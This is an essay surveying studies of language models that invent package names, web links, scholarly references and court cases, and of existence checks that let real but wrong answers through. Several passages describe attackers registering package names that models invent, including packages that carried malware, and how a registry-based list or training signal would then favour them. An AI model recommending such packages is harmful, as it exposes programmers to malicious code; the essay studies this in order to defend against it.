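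A replacement can go wrong, as this extension of an example from Liu and colleagues shows. Protocol Buffers is a format for exchanging data between programs, and its Python package is `protobuf`. Programs load it with `import google.protobuf`, so a model may write `pip install google-protobuf`, a name that isn't on the list. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to `google-protobuf`, 0.28 to `protobuf` and 0.02 in total to real packages whose names begin with `google-`. Removing the whole invented name would raise the probability of `protobuf` to 0.28/0.30, or 93%.

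PackMonitor blocks one token at a time, however, and it allows `google` if some real names begin that way. The model therefore starts with `google` 72% of the time, and the command then ends with some other package whose name begins with `google-` instead of `protobuf`. That package exists and installs without an error, but it isn't the one the programmer needs. Weighting each token by its future validity, the correction described earlier, would restore the 93%, but PackMonitor doesn't do this.

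The result is better when a model would add an invented ending to the right name, because the automaton can make it stop before the ending. Of the 104 names that all of Churilov's models invented, 54 differ from a registered name by a single added, missing or changed character. But the automaton can easily steer a model to the registered name only if the two names begin alike, and a similar spelling doesn't make it the package the model should have recommended.

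Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, measured how often a similar real name is the right one. Their software checks each function call against the contents of the Python package and replaces an unknown function name with the real one closest in spelling. It detected 93 of 110 mistyped calls, and the repair produced correct code in 77 of those 93. At most about 17% of the detected names were therefore replaced with a real but wrong name. In one such case, the software changed `np.arrya` to `np.array`, but the task was to calculate an average, which needed `np.mean`. Misspellings are an easy case for this method, whereas a package name that a model has put together from plausible words may not resemble any correct name.

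For packages, Djire and colleagues propose a score called package utility. They based each request on the description of a real package, and counted as suitable that package and those with the most similar descriptions. If $G$ is the set of packages that a model recommends and $R$ is the suitable set, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|},$$

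and the score combines the two in the same way as F1. Averaged over models and defences, precision was 13.1% when only the original package counted as suitable and 14.8% when ten packages did. Yet under every defence, at least 62% of the recommended names existed on average. Around half of the names, or more, were thus real but outside the suitable set.

This score is an indirect measure of wrong answers, because similar descriptions are only a rough guide to what a task needs, and many packages outside the set may have been useful. But it shows how little we can learn about suitability from an existence rate. Calculating it with and without PackMonitor would supply some of the missing evidence.

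### Web requests, with correctness measured

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* reports a comparison of this kind for the names used in web API requests. A web API lets one program send requests to another over the internet, for example to save a project in the planning tool Asana as a template. Each request needs an endpoint, which is a web address plus a method such as "get" or "post", and usually some named arguments. The API's documentation lists all the endpoints and their arguments, so it can serve as a verified list.

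The researchers converted this documentation into rules for constrained decoding and tested them on 23 open models, using 395 tasks for Asana, Slack, Google Calendar and Google Sheets. The model wrote the whole request in one version of the test, and only the arguments in the other, where the prompt supplied the right endpoint. The table gives average shares of all tasks. "Illegal" means an endpoint that isn't in the documentation in the first two rows, and an undocumented argument in the last two. The final column gives the remaining share.

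| Task | Restriction | Right | Illegal | Did not run | Other wrong requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request | No | 13% | 31% | 8% | 48% |
| Whole request | Yes | 28% | 0% | 19% | 53% |
| Arguments only | No | 26% | 39% | 2% | 33% |
| Arguments only | Yes | 57% | 0% | 15% | 28% |

With whole requests, the illegal share fell by 31 points, while right answers rose by 15 points, code that didn't run by 11 and other wrong requests by only 5. With arguments only, right answers rose by 31 points and other wrong requests became rarer.

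These averages leave out any model that produced no runnable code. Several Qwen and Llama models produced none without the restriction but some with it, so the rows for whole requests cover slightly different sets of models. The improvement is still real, because every model gave more right answers on these tasks with the restriction. Code Llama 70B, for example, went from 30% to 50% on whole requests.

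The gains are large partly because the rules do more than ensure that names exist. Once the model chooses an endpoint, they allow only the arguments that belong to it, require values of the right type, and prevent the model from closing the request before it has supplied every required argument. A list of package names contains no comparable information about which package goes with which task, so we can't expect the same gains from PackMonitor.

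The restriction was less reliable on 28 tasks from real programs. Average correctness still rose, but correctness on whole requests fell for 6 of the 23 models, probably because more of their code failed to run.

The experiments also produced a name that was real but wrong. Asana accepts an optional argument called `opt_pretty`, which makes replies easier for people to read during testing. When the prompt included the documentation, many models added this argument to requests that didn't need it. The restriction allowed it because it is a legal argument. With arguments only, adding documentation to the restriction lowered average correctness by 14%.

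### Retraining instead of blocking

Developers can also try to make a model invent fewer packages in the first place, by fine-tuning it on examples that contain only real ones. Spracklen and others did this in their original study, and Liu and colleagues compared the resulting models with PackMonitor on programming questions from that study:

| | DeepSeek-Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, original model | 16.14% | 26.28% |
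| Invented packages, fine-tuned | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Invented packages, PackMonitor | 0% | 0% |
| HumanEval score, original model | 72.6% | 18.3% |
| HumanEval score, fine-tuned | 45.7% | 4.3% |
| HumanEval score, PackMonitor | 72.6% | 18.3% |

Fine-tuning greatly reduced the number of invented package names, but DeepSeek-Coder then solved over a third fewer programming problems, and CodeLlama solved over three-quarters fewer. Liu and colleagues couldn't run the HFuzzer test on the fine-tuned models because the models often failed to follow the required answer format.

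A newer method, described in *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this damage. It has a model answer programming questions, then checks each package in the answers against PyPI. Training raises the probability of the tokens in real names and lowers the probability of those in invented ones, while keeping the model's predictions for all other tokens close to the original model's. In an early version without this constraint, the model's programming ability deteriorated badly. When a question no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it, so that it learns more than the answers to a fixed set of questions.

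In a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate of invented packages fell from 21.23% to 2.56%, and the average score on programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. In a 16-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 27.75% to 6.13%, and the programming score fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The evidence covers only these two models and 40 test questions, all variants of the 20 questions used in training.

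This method doesn't check whether the packages are right either, because its training signal comes from the registry. One test question was how to write a fast web framework. Training moved probability from two invented names to `wsgiref` and `uvicorn`, a real web server. But `wsgiref` comes with Python, so a programmer doesn't need to install it.

### Registered packages that are not safe

All of these methods accept a package because it is in the registry, but attackers can register packages too. When an attacker registers a name the model invented, the name becomes wrong-but-real, even though the model hasn't changed. If a developer then updates PackMonitor's list from the registry, PackMonitor will let the name through, and it may be the name the model was most likely to write. The training method in *LLM Ghostbusters* would reinforce the malicious name, as Spracklen and colleagues themselves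 warn.

Churilov measured how often people register such names. The five models had invented 2,282 different names, and 25 of them were in a registry about six months later. At least one of the 25 had contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty. Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22, and some may belong to researchers who reserved a name to protect it.

Churilov's list of 104 names that all the models invented was public by mistake for six months, which made it possible to test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. By the end, one of the published names had been registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. With so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

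At least 23 of the names the models suggested had already been used for packages containing malware, which the registries later removed. Ten of these packages were on PyPI and no longer exist there, so an up-to-date list would exclude them. The other 13 were on npm, where their names still exist as harmless placeholders. These would pass an existence check, although they are useless as packages.

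In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found far more suspicious packages that exist. They gave 300 programming requests, about a third of them deliberately misleading, to a small Llama model, with a larger one as a fallback. Their software flagged 179 package names. Half were not on PyPI, and the rest had PyPI entries that looked suspicious, mainly because they listed no maintainer or no link to the code on GitHub. Several of the packages that exist resemble well-known projects, such as `camelot` (the usual package is `camelot-py`) and `skimage` (`scikit-image`).

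One half is probably too high. Raj and Sahu did not examine each package, and their software also collects names from import statements, some of which are correct. For example, a program that uses `scikit-image` contains `import skimage`. The name `pil`, used to import the package Pillow, accounts for 36 of the roughly 90 flags in this group. The danger arises when a programmer or an automated coding tool sees the import and installs the package with the same name. PackMonitor would not prevent this, because that name is in the registry.

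Developers can respond with a curated list of reviewed packages. PackMonitor accepts any list, so a company can supply its own approved packages, including private ones. Spracklen and colleagues likewise recommend training only with a copy of the registry that someone has checked for malicious registrations.

Reviewing hundreds of thousands of packages by hand is impractical, but simple rules can flag some of the suspicious ones. Raj and Sahu found that a rule based only on the maintainer and the GitHub link identified suspicious packages as well as their trained classifier did. An attacker can probably evade the rule by filling in both fields, but Raj and Sahu did not test this.

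A package's age is harder to fake. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, because the model can't have learned about it. A list limited to older packages would have excluded all 25 names that people registered after Churilov's test. It would also exclude every useful new package and still include undiscovered malware from before the cut-off date.

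Curation also makes wrong replacements more likely. If a company has approved 500 packages and a task needs a different one, PackMonitor still forces the model to complete one of the 500. The same happens when a task needs a package newer than the list. Liu and colleagues suggest updating the list regularly, but an automatic update also adds any packages attackers have registered since the last one. A developer could reduce wrong replacements by adding an entry that means "no approved package fits", like NIL in entity linking. The programmer could then look for a suitable package and ask someone to review it.

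## Links and scholarly references that pass an existence check

A package name is a single string, and one lookup shows whether it is in the registry. A scholarly reference has a title, authors, a journal or conference, a year and often a link. Any of these can be wrong while the rest are right, and even if they are all right, the source may not support the claim it is cited for.

### Three failures and the checks that catch them

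- **The source does not exist.** A 2025 paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, searched the main databases and found no such article. An existence check catches this.
- **The title is real, but the authors or other details are false.** Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a reference with the correct title, conference and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) of a real paper on AI code generation. It named three prominent researchers as the authors, and none of them had written it. Catching this takes a details check, which compares each field with the database record.
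- **The source is real but does not support the claim.** Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gives the example of a model that wrote about the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine and cited a record number in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The number belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Only a support check catches this.

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a guide for university teachers, recommends first checking whether each reference exists, because this eliminates most of the completely invented ones, and then comparing the details of the rest.

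The result of an existence check depends on which part of the reference it covers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) shows a reference to a nonexistent paper on language learning, with a link that opens a real paper on a different subject. This reference would pass a check of the link but fail a check of the title. The reference with three false authors passes both checks.

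Software that checks details has to decide how much error to tolerate. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compare each reference with the closest database record and calculate

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

where $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure how well the title, authors, year and venue match, each from 0 to 1. They count a reference as existing if $s$ is at least 0.85. A real title with the right year and venue but entirely false authors scores 0.80 and narrowly fails. If half of the authors are right, it scores 0.90 and passes. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, use a stricter rule, under which a mismatch in any one field makes the whole reference fake, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints that later appeared in a journal.

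### Links that lead nowhere

Many chatbots now search the web and link to the pages they cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten such systems' answers to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports.

Their software requests each address. If the server returns an error or doesn't respond, the link is non-resolving. The software then looks for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, Rao and colleagues count the link as invented. These are five of the ten systems:

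| System | Links | Non-resolving | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Across all ten, between 3% and 13% of links were invented. An earlier study by Kevin Wu and others concluded that models with web search don't invent links, but that evidently doesn't hold beyond the medical questions it covered.

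The stale links give a clue to where a system gets its addresses. A search index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies links from search results should cite a few of them. GPT-4o cited none among its 387 links, whereas at the Claude model's rate it would have cited about 19. This is consistent with GPT-4o writing some addresses from memory, although Rao and colleagues could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm it.

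The classification counts a real page as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it. This can inflate the rates, but Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors. When they opened a sample of those pages in a real browser, however, 99.7% were live or merely blocked, so leaving them out can't have hidden many invented links. The true rates could therefore be somewhat higher or lower. The classification also counts a link as good if any page loads, whatever the page is about.

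Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link-checking tool called urlhealth and asked them 435 questions written by experts. The tool is 83 lines of code and labels each link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. The models could check their links, revise their answers and check again.

| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
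| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The improvement is large, but the remaining rates are probably underestimates. The "unknown" category covers paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts, and in a browser test of 600 such links from an earlier run, 11% were dead. If the same proportion is dead here, the rates would rise by between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points. A more detailed breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which is more than the reported total of 0.6%. The breakdown may include links that the model proposed and later dropped, but the paper does not explain the difference.

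The tool only reports on links, and the model has to act on the report. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links already flagged by the tool, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work. Ordinary code that deletes flagged links would avoid this problem. Rao and colleagues also suggest letting a model link only to pages it has visited. Those pages would in effect be a verified list that the system builds as it searches.

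The experiment shows that $f$, the invented share, fell, but not what replaced the invented links. A model that learns that a link is dead can replace it with a page that supports the claim, replace it with one that doesn't, or drop the citation. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question with the tool, compared with 46.4 in an earlier, larger run without it, so it may have dropped many. The comparison is loose because Rao and colleagues took the earlier count from the search tool's records, which can include pages that the answer never cited. They didn't test whether any page supported the claim beside it, and they describe whether the source exists as a logically prior question.

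### How often models invent references, and how many reach print

Invented references are more common than invented links when models list scholarly papers. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, most from 2025, for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science, and looked for each title in several databases and on the web. Of the 331,809 references they could read, half had no close match, and letting the models search online made no consistent difference. The invented share ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.9%. Recent papers have had little time to appear in a model's training text, and the invented share rose with the supposed publication date, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025.

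Models give fewer verifiable references when asked for recent work. Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four older models without web access to support 144 claims with references. When they limited Claude Sonnet to a range of years, typically the last five, the share of references they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. Yet across all the models and prompts with a date limit, at most 2.7% of references broke the limit. The models could easily meet the limit by writing an allowed year, but the researchers could not find most of the papers they named.

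Authors remove some invented references before they publish. To find those that remain, Xu and colleagues extracted 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 whose titles had no close match, and 16 research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers. Another 1,301 were valid, and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Deleting every flagged reference would therefore have removed more valid references than invalid ones.

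Sakai and colleagues used a similar method on 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences and found invented references in 295. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. Denny and colleagues examined 113,588 references in computing education and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. At the field's largest conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

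| Source | Field | Papers affected, earlier | Papers affected, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing | 0% (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | Computing education, largest conference | 3 papers (2025) | 2.3% (2026) |

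The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers counted different things. Xu and colleagues start from titles that have no match, so a real title with false authors never reaches their human checkers. Denny and colleagues count such references as invented. These were 17 of the 30 invented references they found, so checking titles alone would have missed more than half. Bienz and colleagues found 38 references with untraceable or reworded titles and 46 with mostly wrong authors. The two groups overlap, but at least 8 of the 46 must have had a real title.

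Web search doesn't prevent errors of this kind either. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that about half of the reference entries written by models with search had at least one wrong field. The most effective remedy in those tests was to have ordinary code look up each entry in a database and correct it. Here a restriction does correct wrong output, because the database record contains the right authors and page numbers.

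Some untraceable references did not come from language models. Xu and colleagues found one in a 2022 paper, before chatbots were common. To account for such cases, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, tried to match 111 million references from four archives of scientific papers and subtracted the share that had no match before chatbots. They estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. By August, the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology archive, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. Journals caught few of them. When affected bioRxiv papers were later published in journals, 85.3% of the untraceable references were still there.

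An invented reference can start to pass existence checks once it is in print. Xu and colleagues found the same garbled title of a real paper, *AugMix*, in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar listed 220 citations of the garbled version. The matching method of Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it, so it could accept an error that enough authors have copied. Bienz and colleagues traced another invented title to ResearchGate, where anyone can upload papers. On the day of the conference's submission deadline, someone had posted an unfinished text with empty figures under that title. The source now exists but is worthless, like a package that an attacker registers under an invented name.

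### Why the real references are mostly famous ones

The references that models get right tend to be highly cited papers. Rao and colleagues summarise two studies by Andres Algaba and others. In the larger one, GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% in their field.

The likely reason is the same one that made models better at naming films than toys. The title of a much-cited article appears thousands of times in a model's training text, while that of a rarely cited one appears perhaps once or never. In Xu and colleagues' repeated runs, the most frequent references were famous papers such as "NeRF" in computer graphics and "U-Net" in computer vision, while invented references tended to change from run to run.

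An existence check can strengthen a model's bias toward famous papers. Suppose a model produces 60 references to famous papers and 40 to obscure ones, and gets 90% of the famous titles right but only 10% of the obscure ones. Deleting every reference that fails the check leaves 54 famous papers and 4 obscure ones, which raises the famous share from 60% to 93% even though every deletion was correct. Replacing the failures with real titles may not help, because the titles the model rates most probable are also likely to be famous. Entity linkers have a similar bias when they default to the most popular entity with a given name.

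The same probably applies to a filter that needs no database, described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). Of the 69,557 references that ten models produced, 16.5% were accurate, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models gave independently. But models are most likely to agree on papers that all of them have seen many times.

Published work shows signs of the bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that in papers containing some untraceable references, the real references favoured more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers did. They call this evidence suggestive. The affected papers also tended to come from researchers who had published less, and newcomers to a field may cite its best-known work with or without a chatbot.

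A famous paper may support a general statement well, but it is less likely to contain the specific result that a sentence reports. When it doesn't, the researchers who found that result lose the credit.

### Does the source support the claim?

Jeong checked both whether citations existed and whether they supported the claims they were attached to. Three models with publicly available weights answered unsolved biomedical questions with the help of ten research databases. Of their 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to records that do not exist. A language model then compared the claims with the titles and abstracts of the sources it could find. It judged that 37.4% of the sources fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not.

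By that count, a perfect existence check would have caught 35 bad citations and missed about 740. A second judge, from a different company, was more lenient and rejected 10.6% of the real sources, so the check would still have missed about 500. Both figures are uncertain because the first judge was one of the three models under test (though it rated its own citations lowest), and in a small check, people who weren't medical experts agreed only moderately with the judges.

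The low rate of invention may partly reflect PubMed's practice of numbering records roughly in sequence. If a model gets a digit wrong, the result usually belongs to another real paper. In the vaccine example, the model named the right trial in its text and got only the number wrong. Most possible clinical trial registration numbers are unused, so a wrong one usually matches no record, and most of one model's invented identifiers were trial registrations. An existence check is informative only if a wrong name is unlikely to be real by chance, as was the case for the product codes in recommender systems but not for PubMed numbers.

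Jeong also examined reference answers that another language model had written for grading. Almost every PubMed number in them was real, but in a sample of about 360, the cited source did not support the claim 74% of the time.

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested research agents on the open web. They gave 130 questions to agents built on 14 models. For each citation, they recorded whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

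| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Every link from GPT-5.4 worked, but fewer than half of its citations supported the facts they were cited for. Across the leading models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts, so a model's share of working links is a poor guide to how often its citations support the facts.

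Onweller and colleagues found that a smaller share of facts was supported when an agent searched more. As they raised the number of times the agent could use its tools from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Checking only whether links worked would not have revealed this decline, because over 92% still did, and over 92% of pages were still on topic. They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

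The method may exaggerate the failures. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The judge of relevance read only the first 5,000 characters of each page. The paper leaves unclear whether the judge of facts read the same shortened text. If it did, it counted facts found further down the page as unsupported.

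Other tests have given much better results. Rao and colleagues report that DeepResearch Bench, the source of some of these questions, measured citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for a Claude model with search. Differences in method probably account for much of the gap, so a single support rate for research agents would be misleading. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, no current test both traces a claim through its citation to the passage in the source and checks whether the source is reliable.

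### Following a citation through the check

These results show that real sources often fail to support claims, but not that existence checks cause this. Jeong's models had no existence check between the draft and the final answer. Rao and colleagues' models had one, but no test of whether the sources supported the claims. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures support for the same citations before and after an existence check. Such checks could plausibly replace invented references with real ones that don't support the claim, but these studies do not measure that shift.

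A model may keep the claim and change only the source, which is one reason to expect the shift. Rao and colleagues cite work by Jonas Wallat and others on systems that retrieve documents before they answer. In up to 57% of citations, the model had apparently written the statement from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. A model told that its link is dead could easily do the same with the next search result. But a second search might also turn up a better source or lead the model to correct the claim.

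To find out, researchers could save each answer before the model uses the link checker, then record whether it replaces, keeps or deletes each flagged citation. Judges who don't know which version they are reading would compare every claim with its source. From their judgments of the replacements, researchers could calculate $r$, the share of formerly invented citations that become wrong-but-real. The judges should also read the claims whose citations the model deleted, because an unsupported claim can stay in the answer without its citation.

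## Court cases that exist but do not say what is claimed

Lawyers have good reason to read the cases an opponent's brief cites, because any mistake they find helps their client. If the mistake is serious, the judge may describe it in a public ruling. Court records therefore document both invented cases and real ones that briefs describe incorrectly.

In the best-known ruling, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such rulings worldwide. On October 12, 2026, it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*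 (Hicks, 2026).

### What a case-law lookup checks

American lawyers identify a published ruling by the volume and page where it was printed. The citation for *Mata*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, refers to page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement. An added page number points to a particular passage.

Citation Lookup, a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project, takes a case citation and opens the matching case in CourtListener, the project's database of court opinions. The web page handles one citation at a time. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't find. If a model has given an invented case the volume and page of a real one, the lookup opens the real case, so the reader still has to compare the names.

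Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, matches four kinds of mistake with the checks that catch them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Citation Lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| The case is real, but a court has overturned it or set it aside | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated each case |
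| The brief concedes or drops an argument and so harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The lookup catches only the first of these. Citators have existed for decades, but they come with paid subscriptions, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. The project is promoting its own tools, but Hicks says the lookup doesn't test whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

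False quotations fall between the first two rows. A program can detect an invented quotation by searching the opinion for the quoted words, without anyone having to understand the case. Checking a paraphrase usually requires someone to read the opinion.

### The Stanford study of 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. By early 2024, both sold AI tools that retrieved documents from their own databases before answering. Magesh and colleagues, researchers at Stanford and Yale, tested three of these tools and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a database.

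The researchers used 202 questions, which they registered publicly beforehand so that they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or on a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers scored all the answers by hand. Another person also scored a sample of 48 and agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of them.

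Scorers marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement. They marked a correct answer misgrounded if its sources did not support its main claims. For example, an answer that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage was correct, but it would be misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. A misgrounded answer may satisfy someone who only wants to know the law, but it is of little use to a lawyer who has to cite authority in court.

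Magesh and colleagues counted both kinds as hallucinations. They called a response accurate if it was correct and supported, and incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no source for its main claims. The last column below gives hallucinations as a share of all responses except the incomplete ones.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
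| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it often gave no usable answer. It searched only guides written by the company's lawyers, not cases. When it gave a complete answer, that answer was wrong or misgrounded nearly half the time.

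All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Retrieval may well have helped, since the Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4, although the products also differed in other ways. Withholding answers explains part of the difference. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct responses, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Many of the errors involved real cases. The Westlaw tool cited *Robers v. United States* as holding that a lender who receives the collateral on a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The Supreme Court had held the opposite. The tool also presented a statement by the defendant company as the court's view in a case about the virtual world Second Life. In another error, it wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court ruling on federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

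Retrieving better documents would have prevented only some of these errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI but to 20% of those by the Westlaw tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, often when it had found relevant documents but misread them. (A hallucination could have several causes.) The Westlaw tool's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

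A check on the sources may have caused one error. Westlaw puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on some point. Magesh and colleagues noticed that its AI tool never cited flagged cases in the answers they examined, but repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing them. One answer gave a supposed exception to a rule about which court may decide a dispute, which came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out the flagged ones. If so, the filter made the error harder to check by removing the citation to its source.

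The tools also still fabricated material. The Westlaw tool made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, and another commentator reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025.

These figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool after the test. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions to test the companies' claims, so the rates are not estimates for everyday use.

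### What later tests found

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show which errors remain, but they don't show how far the 2024 rates have fallen, because they use different questions and mostly different systems.

Models without access to a database still do badly. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen and Yin, 2026) tested 21 models on tasks based on 1,000 American court opinions. On the tasks that required models to recall cases, 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time. Misleading answers included real but unsuitable cases as well as invented ones. Larger models and models trained on legal texts did only slightly better.

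Models also struggle with long legal reasoning. In *CourtReasoner* (2025), a benchmark in which models argue both sides of a dispute, more than 53% of the outputs from leading models contained irrelevant citations, and more than 60% contained invalid arguments. These figures are about a year old, and newer models may do better.

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published a test in 2026 that uses cases from CourtListener and federal court records from another Free Law Project archive. In part of the test, the models could search CourtListener. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, made concessions the client didn't need to make, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The cases cited in these briefs were real, so looking them up would not have revealed these mistakes. Hicks gives no error rates, so we can't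 tell from this account whether such mistakes are common.

Both organisations have an interest in the result. The Free Law Project supplied the data and the search connection, and Harvey offers its customers a product with more than 9 million CourtListener opinions. A vendor can gain when general-purpose models do poorly on a test, as well as when its own product does well.

A model's score also depends on how a company selects its questions. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, March 2026) describes another Harvey test, made up of research problems that leading models could not solve even with web search. A low score on such a test shows that hard problems remain, but not how often a model fails on ordinary ones.

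Thomson Reuters (2026), which sold two of the tools in the Stanford study, has its own benchmark, CoCoBench. In one task, an AI agent receives only an antitrust complaint against a client. It must research the law and write the client a memo on possible defences. The company argues that pass-or-fail scoring can hide errors that an experienced lawyer would notice.

The most encouraging result is that language models can be good at checking claims about a case against the court's opinion. American lawyers often follow a citation with a short summary in brackets of what the case decided. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, turned recent decisions by New York's highest court into 3,396 claims of this type and tested whether models could tell if the cited opinion supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best models were right up to 97% of the time without special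 training.

A good support check would answer much of the sceptics' argument. If a checker misses real but wrong cases no more often than invented ones, a restriction can't increase the number of errors that get through, even if it turns every invented case into a real but wrong one. With the weaker checker in the earlier example, this held only if the restriction turned no more than 40% of invented cases into real but wrong ones.

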